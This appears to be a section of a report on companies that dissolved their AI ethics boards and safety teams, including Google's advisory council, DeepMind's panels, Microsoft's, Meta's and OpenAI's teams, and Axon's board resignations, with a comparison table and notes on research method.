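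At its first meeting, the council would have tested Google's internal draft policy on face recognition before the company made a decision. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that she and the other members were going to spend a whole day on it, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Google had told them it wanted people who would be forceful and critical but willing to change their minds.

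Google's council ended because of objections to the members Google chose. One invited member declined within a week, and Google employees started a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on gay and transgender people, according to Time. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) reported that thousands of people signed, including some outside Google. The drone company executive's appointment also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended.

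The closure of Google's council shows that a firm can undermine a board by choosing members its own staff won't accept. It is not evidence that outside advice fails, because the council had no chance to constrain anything. Google promised to find other ways to get outside opinions and kept its internal reviews. Axon faced similar objections in 2018 but kept its board and let members help choose their colleagues.

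### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a contract would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. If so, the board had a stronger mandate than any other body described here, but the mandate covered only a technology that did not yet exist.

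Neither Google nor DeepMind named the board's members, although *1843* reported that DeepMind's three founders were among them. No public record shows what information the board received or whether it influenced any decision. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that Google created after buying DeepMind and that met only once, but it is unclear whether this was the same body. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

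The reviewers of DeepMind's health unit worked more openly. The unit worked with British hospitals on Streams, an app that alerted doctors to signs of kidney damage. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid outsiders to examine the unit's work and publish an annual report. They could question staff and had a budget to commission their own investigations.

In their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers criticised DeepMind's original agreement to use patients' data for being unclear. That month the British data regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers urged DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google. There is no public example of the reviewers stopping or delaying a product.

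Five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British organisation and that the panel would probably not suit a global one. That may be true, but patients had the most reason to want independent reviewers when Google was taking over the app. The reviewers had just asked about DeepMind's relationship with Google, and they had no power to delay the move or continue under the new owner. Google withdrew Streams in 2021.

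### Teams inside Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 employees in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Its members could see products before launch. They warned that an image generator could imitate living artists and harm their income, and suggested blocking artists' names in users' requests.

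Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing Bing Image Creator without a safeguard its ethics and society team had proposed. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. In March 2023 it eliminated the team as part of 10,000 layoffs. An executive had told staff earlier that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI.

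Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, studied problems such as bias in the company's systems. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before other teams adopted its proposals. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said those employees would continue to work on responsible AI.

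OpenAI has disbanded at least three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune later reported that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for much smaller amounts. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

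The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. It closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned partly to publish more freely. Brundage had also been an early member of Axon's ethics board and was one of the nine who resigned from it. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. Its head became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the other members moved to other teams.

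None of these five teams is known to have had a vote on releases. The bodies with a formal part in approving products survived at both Microsoft (the Office of Responsible AI) and OpenAI (the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' safety committee). A formal role may protect a review team, because a firm that closes the team has to rewrite its release process. Another possible explanation is that firms give such a role only to reviewers they already trust.

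### What the dissolved bodies had in common

The firms decided whether each of these bodies existed and how it was funded, but they did not always control its membership or publications. Axon's board helped choose its own members, and DeepMind's health reviewers could publish criticism.

| Body | Who chose its members | Could it publish criticism? | Say over release | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
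| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Axon, later with the board | Yes, on public products | Advice only | Nine of twelve resigned |
| Google's external council | Google | Google planned a summary | Advice only | Google cancelled it |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not disclosed | No known reports | Reportedly control of a future technology | No public account |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Yes, every year | None | Their unit moved to Google |
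| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Microsoft | No formal right known | Advice only | Layoffs |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | Meta | No formal right known | None known | Meta reassigned its staff |
| OpenAI's three teams | OpenAI | No formal right known | None known | OpenAI dissolved them |

What outsiders learned depended mostly on whether a group published its work. Axon's board and DeepMind's health reviewers published reports that anyone can compare with the firms' later conduct. Former employees have given a few accounts of Microsoft's team, which Microsoft partly disputes. DeepMind's ethics board may have had the most formal power, but it published no work by which to judge it.

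The reasons for closure also differed. Axon was the only firm that lost its reviewers by openly acting against their advice. Google's council closed because of a dispute over its members, and DeepMind's health panel closed because of a change of ownership within the same group. Companies cut staff and reorganise for reasons unrelated to ethics. Microsoft was dismissing thousands of other employees when it closed its team, though a team that executives considered essential would probably have survived the cuts.

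A legal duty to keep a committee would make outright closure harder, though a firm could still replace its members.

### Whether a resignation constrains the firm

One defence of advisory boards is that even a powerless board constrains a firm a little, because the firm is publicly embarrassed when its advisers leave. Axon is the best evidence for this. Its board voted against a project to build Taser-equipped drones, but the company announced it anyway. Four days later, most of the board resigned and Axon paused the project.

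Axon also faced pressure beyond the resignations. EFF (2022) thanked the many people who had criticised the plan on social media and said it would keep pressing companies that make police technology. One of the nine members also worked for EFF. Some shareholders objected too, including a foundation that later proposed a vote on ending the drone programme. Axon might have held out longer without the resignations, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the wider protest.

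The resignations also seem to have done Axon little harm. The company expected more than $1.5 billion in revenue in 2023 and was soon trying to win public acceptance for armed drones. Members can resign only once, and the firm can then appoint more agreeable successors. The threat of resignation may therefore constrain a firm more than resignation itself, as long as managers believe the threat and would mind the publicity.

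Departures from OpenAI may have led to a stronger body, the Safety and Security Committee, which the company's board created less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism. OpenAI had also just begun training a new model and may have planned the committee anyway. Some former employees were less free than Leike to criticise the company. Vox reported that month that departing staff risked losing their shares if they refused to sign agreements not to disparage OpenAI. The company then said it would not enforce the agreements.

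### The cases nobody reports

A list of boards drawn from news stories will make closure look more common than it is, because journalists rarely write about committees that continue to meet. The closures described here involve six companies, counting DeepMind separately from Google, while more than a hundred companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data claim to have an AI ethics committee.

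A committee's survival doesn't show that it has influence either, because a firm has little reason to close a committee that never objects. Axon's board largely cooperated with the company during its four years and collapsed after their most serious disagreement.

To find out how often committees close, a researcher would need a list of all those that existed in a given year, including those that never made the news, and then check which still met some years later. China's national ethics platform could provide such a list. Officials could also ask why a committee had stopped meeting and whether it had refused a project shortly before.
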